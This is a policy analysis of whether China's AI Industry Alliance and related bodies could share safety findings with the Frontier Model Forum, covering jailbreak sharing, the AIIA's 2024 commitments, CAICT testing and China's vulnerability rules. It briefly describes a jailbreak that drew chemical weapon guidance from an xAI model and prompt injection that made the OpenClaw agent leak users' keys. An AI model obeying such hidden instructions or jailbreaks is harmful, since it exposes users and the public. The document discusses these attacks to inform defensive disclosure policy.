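# Chinese AI industry safety bodies as possible counterparts to the Frontier Model Forum

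## What the Frontier Model Forum shares and what a counterpart would need

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an American non-profit through which six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about the safety and security of their most advanced models. Since March 2025 its members have had a confidential arrangement for sharing information about flaws in their models, people who attack them, and dangerous abilities found in testing. No Chinese company is a member, although Chinese companies also build advanced models and presumably face many of the same problems. At first glance, several Chinese organisations look like possible counterparts with which FMF members or Western governments could exchange such findings. Judging whether any of them could serve as a counterpart requires knowing fairly exactly what the FMF does, much of which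 is secret.

### Who belongs and why rivals joined

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023. In their launch announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they tasked it with supporting safety research, identifying good practice and setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies and governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*).

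The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 also include the idea of such a forum, and mention sharing information on new capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that turns those commitments into checkable indicators, adds that such a forum has to restrict who can join and what members do with the information.

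The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) public *Membership* criteria require a company to prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, to publish guidelines for evaluating their risks, and to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. The company must also support the FMF financially for at least three years. The FMF's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The criteria do not include nationality, so they would allow a strong Chinese developer to apply.

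Executive Director Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) small secretariat, and a board of representatives from member companies oversees the organisation. Most of the six board members named in the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy posts, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. Member fees fund the FMF, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. It says it does not lobby.

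Sharing incidents and near misses can keep one AI company from repeating a competitor's mistake. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists it, along with joint testing and agreed pauses in development, as a remedy for a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure leads each company to skimp on safety even though all of them would be better off if none did. Sharing seems to be one of the easier remedies to adopt, since no company has to slow down.

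A more practical reason for sharing is that some techniques for defeating safeguards work on several companies' models, so a developer that hears about one early can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it.

Sharing also carries risks. A company that shares a weakness reveals it to a competitor, and private dealings between competitors can attract attention under antitrust (competition) law. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies even if it is unfounded, and notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. An intermediary with its own rules and lawyers lowers the antitrust risk somewhat. Felstead nonetheless expects deeper cooperation, including binding commitments, to come from direct dealings between companies.

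### The March 2025 agreement

Before the members had an information-sharing agreement, FMF staff helped notify the right researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several ways of defeating model safeguards and when OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models. Meanwhile, they spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what else the companies could safely exchange. All the members then signed an agreement, according to the Forum's March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary, covers three categories of information and limits sharing to member firms.

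The first category is vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The standard example is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a jailbreak that Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, found in October 2025. It worked across a wide range of harmful requests and got an xAI model to give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI and received only an automated reply. The FMF channel is meant for this kind of finding, although xAI is not an FMF member and the channel is not open to outside researchers.

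The second category is threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The useful information is who the attackers are, what route they take and what traces they leave. If one company catches a group trying to break into the systems that hold its models, the others can search their own records for the same traces.

The third category, capabilities of concern, covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in dangerous ways. A research fund that the FMF now manages paid for a test of one such capability, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. If an unreleased model scored unexpectedly high, its developer could share that result with the other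 five.

These categories cover much, but probably not all, of what a developer might learn from a harmful event, a near miss or an alarming test result (an "incident finding"). The FMF concentrates on risks to national security and public safety, so an incident in which an AI agent wipes a customer's files by mistake, with no attacker involved, is at best a poor fit for them.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the material. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own safeguards, train a model to resist the jailbreaks, or prepare its incident plans. The list would not cover using a rival's test results to time a product launch.

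How members exchange the material is much less clear. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the FMF maintains a private channel, and called the arrangement a "side agreement" to which all members are party. That wording suggests that joining the FMF and joining the exchange are separate steps, which matters for any outsider that might want to join the exchange but not the FMF. The FMF says it has built legal and technical infrastructure to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

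Felstead noted in late 2025 that few details of the mechanism were public, and the FMF has not published the agreement's text. Outsiders cannot tell whether FMF staff read what members share, whether recipients learn which company a finding came from, what happens to a member that breaks the rules on use, or whether a member may give another member's finding to a government. Anyone trying to build a similar body in China, or to connect one to the FMF, would have to settle each of these points without a published example to follow.

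Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since people could use a library of working jailbreaks to cause harm. The case for keeping the rules secret seems weaker.

### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the fullest account of the results. It states that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The FMF has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could as easily come from a legitimate researcher as from someone planning harm. In its May issue brief, the FMF wrote that the first year had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

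Neither document gives the number of items shared, a date, a worked case or the name of a company that changed something as a result. The claims may well be true, but they come from an organisation that its members fund and oversee, and nobody outside can check them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for members to use the channel heavily and for figures on its use to be public. Gleave works with the industry as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. The request is modest, since a quarterly count of items in each category would show whether the channel is busy or idle and give an attacker almost no information.

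In autumn 2026 the FMF released a scheme for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. The FMF is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. Security experts from the member companies wrote the scheme together, which is decent evidence that the relationships behind the channel exist, though how much the members share through it remains unknown.

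*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against hidden sabotage, criticises the FMF arrangement for lacking government participation and the legal protections that companies need before they will share sensitive material. It proposes a formal centre, modelled on the one American banks use for cyber threats, with cloud companies and security agencies as members alongside the developers. Meserole argued before Congress for strengthening the existing channels, pointing out that many developers already have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government. Both positions accept that companies share information with each other through the FMF and that each developer communicates with the US government separately. A Western government therefore could not currently receive findings from China through the FMF.

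The FMF may not remain the only industry body of its kind. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) reports that three FMF members plan a new safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Most of the May 2026 issue brief is about the differences between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often use interchangeably. The distinction is useful well beyond the FMF, and the table summarizes it.

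| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, with no need for a triggering event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | The reporting company and a regulator or oversight body | The developer's own teams, those affected, sometimes outside specialists or agencies |

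Suppose a developer discovers that a certain jailbreak makes its model write working attack code. Telling the other FMF members, so that they can test their own models, is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to break into a hospital's computers, and the law requires the developer to formally notify the regulator, that notification is incident reporting. Blocking the criminal's accounts, repairing the safeguard and helping the hospital recover are incident response. One discovery can lead to all three, and each involves different people and different rules about who may know what.

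The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented in May 2026 at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. A Chinese authority that collects compulsory reports would therefore be the counterpart of a Western regulator, not of the FMF.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues in the brief that near misses and minor anomalies generally belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing something with other companies should not by itself create a duty to report it. Its members have an interest in this view because they would bear the burden of a broad reporting law, but the reasoning is sound. If describing a near miss to a competitor automatically brought in the regulator, a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to keep quiet, and other companies would lose the early warnings. The argument is even stronger where the body hosting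 the exchange has close ties to the government.

### Three candidates and five questions

Three Chinese candidates come closest to the FMF's role. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is China's AI industry consortium and works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024 it published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies initially signed. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025 to represent the country in AI safety exchanges abroad. The third candidate is the group of Chinese companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These companies have no joint organisation. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the commitments' wording, which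 includes sharing unpublished detail with "trusted actors".

To serve as a counterpart, a Chinese body must be able to pass a finding from a Chinese company, in usable form, to someone outside China who can act on it, and to pass findings the other way. It does not need the FMF's legal form or budget. The way the FMF works suggests five questions to ask about each body.

1. Do its members hold findings? The FMF's members build, test and operate the models in question, and they cannot join without a process for reviewing safety. A network of universities and policy institutes may understand AI risk very well and still have no incident of its own to describe.

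2. Is there a confidential channel? Six companies, all with headquarters in the same country, needed about a year to agree on what they could share and under what protections. A public pledge or a conference does not do this work, because no company will describe an unrepaired flaw in front of an audience.

3. Who may speak for the members? The FMF itself has no clear answer here. Its published terms keep shared material among the members, and nothing it has published authorises its staff to give a company's finding to an outsider. It does plan to try out sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies, but has not said whether a Chinese one could qualify. A Chinese body would need either a mandate from its members or members willing to deal abroad for themselves.

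4. Does the law allow a finding to go abroad? Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, with a particular request about the copying of models through their outputs. If American companies are unsure what they may tell each other, they will be a good deal less sure about a recipient in Beijing. Chinese companies have their own government's rules to consider.

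5. Would the recipient trust what arrives? FMF members know who is on the other end, and for some kinds of finding they hardly need to. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same afternoon, whoever sent it. A statement that an unreleased model showed a dangerous ability in an internal test is another matter, since the recipient usually cannot repeat the test and has to take the sender's word. The sender has a worry of its own, because a working jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

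## The AI Industry Alliance and its 2024 safety commitments

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) resembles the FMF in that its members include competing AI developers, many of which have signed safety commitments through it, but it is far larger and looser. It had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups at its plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), an account from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. In 2025, the AIIA gained 337 members, held 223 events and published 58 technical specifications.

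Much of this activity concerns getting Chinese industry to use AI. The working groups the AIIA added in 2025 deal with farming, smart ports and companies that provide AI applications. An executive of COFCO, a state-owned food company, was a prominent guest at the plenary. Security governance is one of five work areas for 2026. An exchange of findings about unrepaired flaws could hardly include all 1,439 members, so it would need a much smaller group within the alliance, probably the developers that signed its safety commitments.

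### Ties to CAICT and the industry ministry

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the AIIA's secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general, as the Chinese technology news site IT Home reported in July 2025. Wei Kai, who presented the AIIA's annual report at the February plenary, also works at CAICT. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls the AIIA "a part of CAICT". That may be slightly overstated, since the AIIA has its own members and committees, but CAICT is involved in nearly everything the alliance does on safety.

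CAICT publishes a great deal of research on AI policy, but unlike most Western think tanks, it also tests models, drafts technical standards and collects safety commitments from companies. An American equivalent would have to combine parts of the FMF's secretariat, a standards agency and a testing laboratory.

The industry ministry also has close ties to the AIIA. In 2025 the alliance created a Strategic Committee, chaired by Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister. At the plenary, Gan Xiaobin, deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, set out priorities for AI that ranged from better chips to stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu then named industry self-discipline among the alliance's tasks for the year. Company representatives also hold posts in the AIIA, but the Strategic Committee's vice chair, for example, is an executive at China Mobile, which is state-owned.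 The FMF's board is made up of representatives of its member companies.

In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations on AI governance and drew up the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that this work laid the foundation for China's later regulations on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online. Singer does not trace specific clauses from the pledge into the regulations, so it is hard to judge how much of it became law.

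Still, given this precedent, a company that signs an AIIA pledge early gets a preview of possible rules and perhaps some influence over them. It also has reason to be careful about what it admits, because its account of its own failures could be used to justify a rule that binds it.

### The six commitments

CAICT drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* and published them through the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) in December 2024. The preamble describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community", so CAICT evidently had foreign as well as domestic readers in mind. Each of the six commitments is a paragraph long, and some have much more to do with incidents than others.

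Commitment I covers organisation. Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, and define "realistic safety risk baselines", presumably the level of risk it is willing to accept. It also promises suitable safety measures for open-source projects and clear processes for finding and reducing risks throughout a model's life. The commitment does not mention incidents, although one would expect such a team to keep the company's records of them.

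Under Commitment II, companies test their models before each release or update, using red teams (specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses). For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The list does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are central to the FMF's work. Red-team testing would still find many of the vulnerabilities that FMF members share information about, but the companies do not commit to sharing their findings with anyone.

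Commitment III deals with data and contains the first reference to incidents. Companies promise to detect and promptly address "data poisoning incidents", in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and to encrypt data from their running services and restrict access to it. Poisoning incidents are worth sharing because several developers may well collect the same corrupted text if an attacker plants it on public websites, and the first to notice could warn the others before they train on it. But the commitment covers only what a company does about its own data.

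Commitment IV, on infrastructure, covers incidents most fully. Companies promise to monitor the software and hardware that run their AI systems, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and "identify and report security vulnerabilities in the infrastructure". They also promise an incident response mechanism with emergency procedures, clearly assigned responsibility and improvements afterwards. The commitment does not specify who receives the vulnerability reports, which could be the company's own management, a software supplier or an authority. It also does not specify whether a model failure counts as an incident. A break-in to the servers clearly would, but a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon might not, because the infrastructure may still be working normally. In the FMF's vocabulary, this commitment covers incident response and possibly some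 reporting.

Commitments V and VI concern disclosure to the public. Companies promise to describe their safety measures, state clearly what a model can and cannot do, and warn of potential risks in model documentation or service agreements. They also promise to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to publish the findings, though publication is less suitable for unfixed jailbreaks than for finished studies.

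None of the six commitments mentions near misses or sets up information sharing between companies, so a company could keep all six without telling competitors about any incident.

### Who signed

The first 17 signatories include most of China's leading developers. They committed themselves on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Under their usual English names they are:

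- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is the cloud arm of ByteDance.
- Start-ups that build large language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.ai).
- Older AI and security companies: 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- State-owned telecommunications companies: China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

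Some names on this list are hard to find in the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, because the translation uses registered company names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

Several important developers were not among the first signatories in December 2024, including Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a conference that June at which the heads of these three companies and another leading start-up spoke about safety. Lack of concern does not seem to explain why Baichuan and Moonshot were absent. Baichuan's chief executive had compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's had raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own.

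More companies have joined since. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, puts the total at 22. It does not name the new companies, so some of the missing start-ups may be among them.

The AIIA does well on whether its members hold safety findings, because its signatories train and operate some of the most widely used models in the world. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba must by now have seen many jailbreaks, attempted intrusions and worrying test results.

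### How the text compares with the Seoul commitments

Seven months before the AIIA's announcement, 16 AI companies had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Singer compares the two texts and finds good reason to think that the Chinese drafters took direct inspiration from Seoul. In both, companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can do, and internal structures responsible for safety, and some of the wording is identical. Singer sees a familiar pattern in which China launches its own version of an idea before converging with an international effort. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain.

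The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul commitments on security, with more comprehensive promises about data and infrastructure and a specific line on open-source projects. That line matters because companies such as DeepSeek release model weights, the files that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A developer can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers but not in copies that others have downloaded, so it is more important to warn the people running those copies early.

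The Chinese text is weaker than the Seoul commitments on red lines. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The "baselines" in Commitment I are the closest equivalent to these thresholds, but the text specifies no consequence for crossing one. Singer suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wants AI to drive growth and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, may have wanted to avoid appearing to overregulate.

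Written thresholds make it easier for companies to share test results. A company that has written down which abilities it considers dangerous has a reason to test for them and a clear point at which a result is worth reporting. It can also tell another company which threshold its model has reached, and the other company can look up what that means. An AIIA signatory without thresholds could run the same test, get the same result and have no particular reason to tell anyone.

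The Seoul text also provides for sharing unpublished details with "trusted actors", but the AIIA commitments contain no equivalent. This gap is arguably more serious for a possible FMF counterpart than the lack of red lines, because a company can adopt thresholds on its own but needs partners to exchange information.

### What companies disclosed in July 2025

The commitments had no timetable, but CAICT soon asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on what they had done, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples to follow. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious, but noted that the commitments lacked binding enforcement.

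In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. A CAICT website lists 43 practices, which cover team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. That averages fewer than three practices per company for six commitments, although the list may be a selection, since CAICT calls the practices "typical". As CAICT describes them, the disclosures cover the companies' safety arrangements. A company might explain whom its engineers call in an emergency, which is useful, but a competitor would learn more from an account of an actual emergency at that company.

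No independent body appears to have checked the signatories' disclosures. IT Home reported in July 2025 that CAICT planned joint testing with the signatories. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still described verification as a future step, suggesting that trials in controlled settings and work with third parties could establish whether the disclosures are true. The FMF's claims about its own exchange are just as hard to check, and CAICT has at least published a count and a list.

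It is disputed whether DeepSeek remains committed to its 2024 promises. Elmgren and colleagues describe a "second round" of commitments in July 2025 that did not include DeepSeek. A reader commented under their article that this second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original promises. The comment is anonymous, but it fits CAICT's account, which describes the company disclosures and the July 2025 framework separately. DeepSeek's absence from the framework is therefore weak evidence that it has dropped its 2024 promises.

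The commitments have earned some of the foreign recognition that the preamble hoped for. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, highlighted them. This recognition is for making the promises and is not evidence of how well the companies have kept them.

### Later pledges on AI agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of AIIA commitments, this time on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the commitments in one sentence, without giving their text or naming the signatories. The alliance had already held workshops with CAICT in late 2024 on risks such as cyberattacks by agents. The commitments could naturally include a promise to share information about incidents, because agents act in the outside world and can do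 damage before anyone notices, but it is unclear whether they do.

Chinese companies also make similar promises through bodies other than the AIIA. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 others among its first signatories. All four named companies had signed the AIIA's commitments in 2024. They evidently do not regard the AIIA as their sole representative on safety, and a foreign partner should not assume that an agreement with the alliance would bind them.

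### Findings without an exchange

CAICT's January 2026 report is unusually direct in saying that Chinese industry has no sharing mechanism yet, and that data on vulnerabilities, lessons from real cases and technical defences are scattered among individual companies. Most companies that run into trouble therefore struggle to learn from others that have had the same problem. There is also no common procedure for discovering, reporting, assessing and repairing risks, and some problems keep spreading because companies assess them late or fix them only partly. The report cites the FMF as an example of how companies can share red-teaming cases.

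CAICT runs the AIIA's secretariat and would have had every reason to mention a working exchange, so the omission is strong evidence that the alliance had none at the start of 2026.

CAICT has some findings of its own because it tests models. It built the AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA and more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and includes more than 20 attack methods. In November 2025, CAICT published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, three companies that had signed the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.

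FMF members might share results like these with one another as capabilities of concern. CAICT published them instead, though it generally doesn't name the models in its benchmark results. Readers can see how common a problem is but not whose product has it. This protects the companies and makes the results less useful to anyone who relies on one of those models.

CAICT's tests also reflect Chinese priorities. CAICT acknowledges that Chinese evaluations look mainly at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, whereas foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. It has ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the harm unlikely in the near term, though very severe. A new version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, moves closer to foreign evaluations by adding deception, loss of control and misuse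 in dangerous fields to its scope. However, Concordia AI points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of that scope.

The closest thing to an information exchange is a database of AI vulnerabilities that CAICT is building. Security companies and independent researchers are meant to submit flaws, and CAICT is drafting rules for submitting reports and assessing their value. If shared, the database could eventually give AIIA members early warnings, but CAICT has so far said little about who may read it. Unless developers also receive the findings, the arrangement will be closer to incident reporting than to information sharing.

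### Does state backing help or hurt?

Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and the pledge of 2019 and 2020 had already fed into regulation. In 2025, CAICT asked for details and 18 companies supplied them within seven months of the first signing, which partly supports this argument. A private association with no link to a ministry might have waited much longer, although it is easy for a company to describe its own good practices.

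The same link makes the AIIA look like an arm of government, as its description as part of CAICT implies. This hardly matters for publishing good practice, but it matters a great deal for sharing confidential findings. A company that told the secretariat about a near miss would be telling staff of a think tank that answers to the ministry, and the six commitments don't limit what CAICT may do with the information. The FMF's concern that companies will keep quiet if sharing leads to regulation applies fully here.

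Chinese companies are used to state oversight. Before a public chatbot can launch, cyberspace regulators get access to the model and check its performance, as Concordia AI explains, so the government already knows a good deal about these products. But passing a mandatory test is different from voluntarily reporting a problem that nobody had asked about.

The industry ministry's backing probably helps the AIIA collect information that companies are willing to publish, but makes it harder to collect what they would rather keep private, which is mostly what a counterpart to the FMF would handle. The backing could be more useful to a Western government that wants an official contact than to an American developer that wants to share a jailbreak, because the developer would have to assume that anything it gave the AIIA could reach the ministry.

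## The OpenClaw warnings and China's rules on reporting incidents

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that uses a large language model to operate its user's computer. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by opening files, calling outside services and installing extensions. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that by 10 March 2026 all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. Several local governments had introduced financial incentives for projects like OpenClaw, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). Many Chinese companies were therefore running the same insecure software at once, which makes OpenClaw a good test of how safety information moves between companies, the AIIA and the government.

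### From the first warning to the April guide

The industry ministry gave the first warning. According to Concordia AI, on 5 February the ministry's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which records flaws in hardware and software, reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw.

A wider warning came a month later, on 10 March, when CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, issued a public alert that called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile". OpenClaw has broad permissions on the machine it runs on, so an attacker who gets in can easily take over the whole system. CNCERT pointed to several medium- and high-risk flaws that were already public. It also described prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent reads and follows them, revealing the user's system keys.

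The next day, the NVDB published guidance for offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading. Its "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises, told users to install official updates, limit the agent's exposure to the internet and grant it only the permissions it needs.

On 12 March, the AIIA announced that it would keep tracking the risks of OpenClaw and similar agents and pass on warnings and good security practice to its members "under appropriate conditions", as GMT8 Press' *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026) translates it. It also promised technical exchanges, training, a deployment guide with a checklist, and expert help for members that had trouble assessing or fixing their own systems.

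The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster logo. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). The AIIA released its guide at its plenary meeting in April. The guide gives companies a general framework and self-inspection rules for installing, using and removing OpenClaw-type agents (GMT8 Press, *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released*, 10 April 2026).

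### What AIIA members received

Very little of this was exclusive to AIIA members. The AIIA released the deployment guide publicly, and its self-inspection rules seem to be the checklist the alliance had promised members in March. The AIIA's announcement came two days after CNCERT's alert and five weeks after the ministry's first warning, so the alliance was following the government rather than giving its members early warning.

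The offer included private warnings, but the published accounts do not say whether the AIIA sent any or what they contained. There is no evidence that a member learned of an OpenClaw flaw before the public did. When researchers from CAICT and two universities found a flaw, they published it along with a patch.

The offer of expert help is closer to what the FMF does. To get help, a company has to describe what went wrong in its own systems, which is an incident finding. The AIIA did not say whether it would share these descriptions with other members or whether CAICT could use them for other purposes. It was also collecting good practice from cloud providers and testing their security, so it may well have learned things it kept private.

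Of the FMF's three categories, the OpenClaw warnings mainly fit vulnerabilities, and the flaws CNCERT cited were already public. On threats, the alert described how attacks work but, as Jiang reports it, did not identify any attackers or the traces they leave. The warnings hardly touched on capabilities of concern, because OpenClaw's problem was weak security, not a dangerous ability discovered in a model.

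OpenClaw was also an unusually easy case because it was open-source and did not belong to any of the large Chinese developers, so no AIIA member had to admit a fault in its own product to a competitor. A flaw in a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek would be a much better test of whether the alliance has a working private channel.

### The two-day rule for software flaws

Chinese regulations limit a company's choice of whom to tell when it finds a security flaw. In July 2021, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as current. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reprints the full text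 in English.

Under Article 7, a company that supplies a product must report any flaw in it to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning of the flaw. The report must include the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do. A company that ignores an order to comply, or whose failure to comply has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000). Companies that only operate a network must fix its flaws promptly, but the rules do not require them to report those flaws to the ministry.

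Article 9 bars anyone who finds or collects flaws from giving undisclosed ones to an organisation or person abroad, except the product's supplier. A Tencent researcher who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software may therefore tell Microsoft, but not Google. The FMF supplies no products, so it could not receive the finding under this exception.

It is less clear whether Article 9 applies to a developer that finds a flaw in its own model. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sorts the duties by whom they apply to, and lists the limit on sharing with foreign parties only under finders and collectors. On that reading, DeepSeek could report a flaw in its own product to the ministry and then describe it to an American company. But large developers also employ people to look for flaws, and Article 9 makes no exception for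 those who examine their employer's products. A cautious lawyer would probably assume the limit applies.

It is also uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. The rules do not mention AI. They clearly cover the software around a model, such as an agent, a plug-in or a server, and the NVDB treated OpenClaw this way. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the code works as written. The authorities seem to be widening their view of AI flaws. In April, another state database reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). However, that does not settle whether the two-day reporting deadline applies to jailbreaks.

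The best-known case of enforcement involved open-source software. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used across much of the internet, and told its maintainers directly. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take this to mean that companies must also report flaws they find in other firms' code. If so, the ministry would expect any Chinese cloud company that found a new flaw in OpenClaw to report it.

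Article 10 requires any organisation that sets up a platform for collecting vulnerabilities to register it with the industry ministry, which then informs the police and the internet regulator. A Chinese version of the FMF's channel would very likely need to register if it handled software flaws, so the ministry would at least know that it existed.

### Where a reported flaw goes

The ministry's platform passes each report to a police information centre and to CNCERT, as Article 7 requires. CNCERT shares flaws from its own database with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. They also found that CAICT was one of four bodies overseeing the reporting platform, so the institution that would host an AIIA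 exchange has a role in the state's collection of vulnerabilities.

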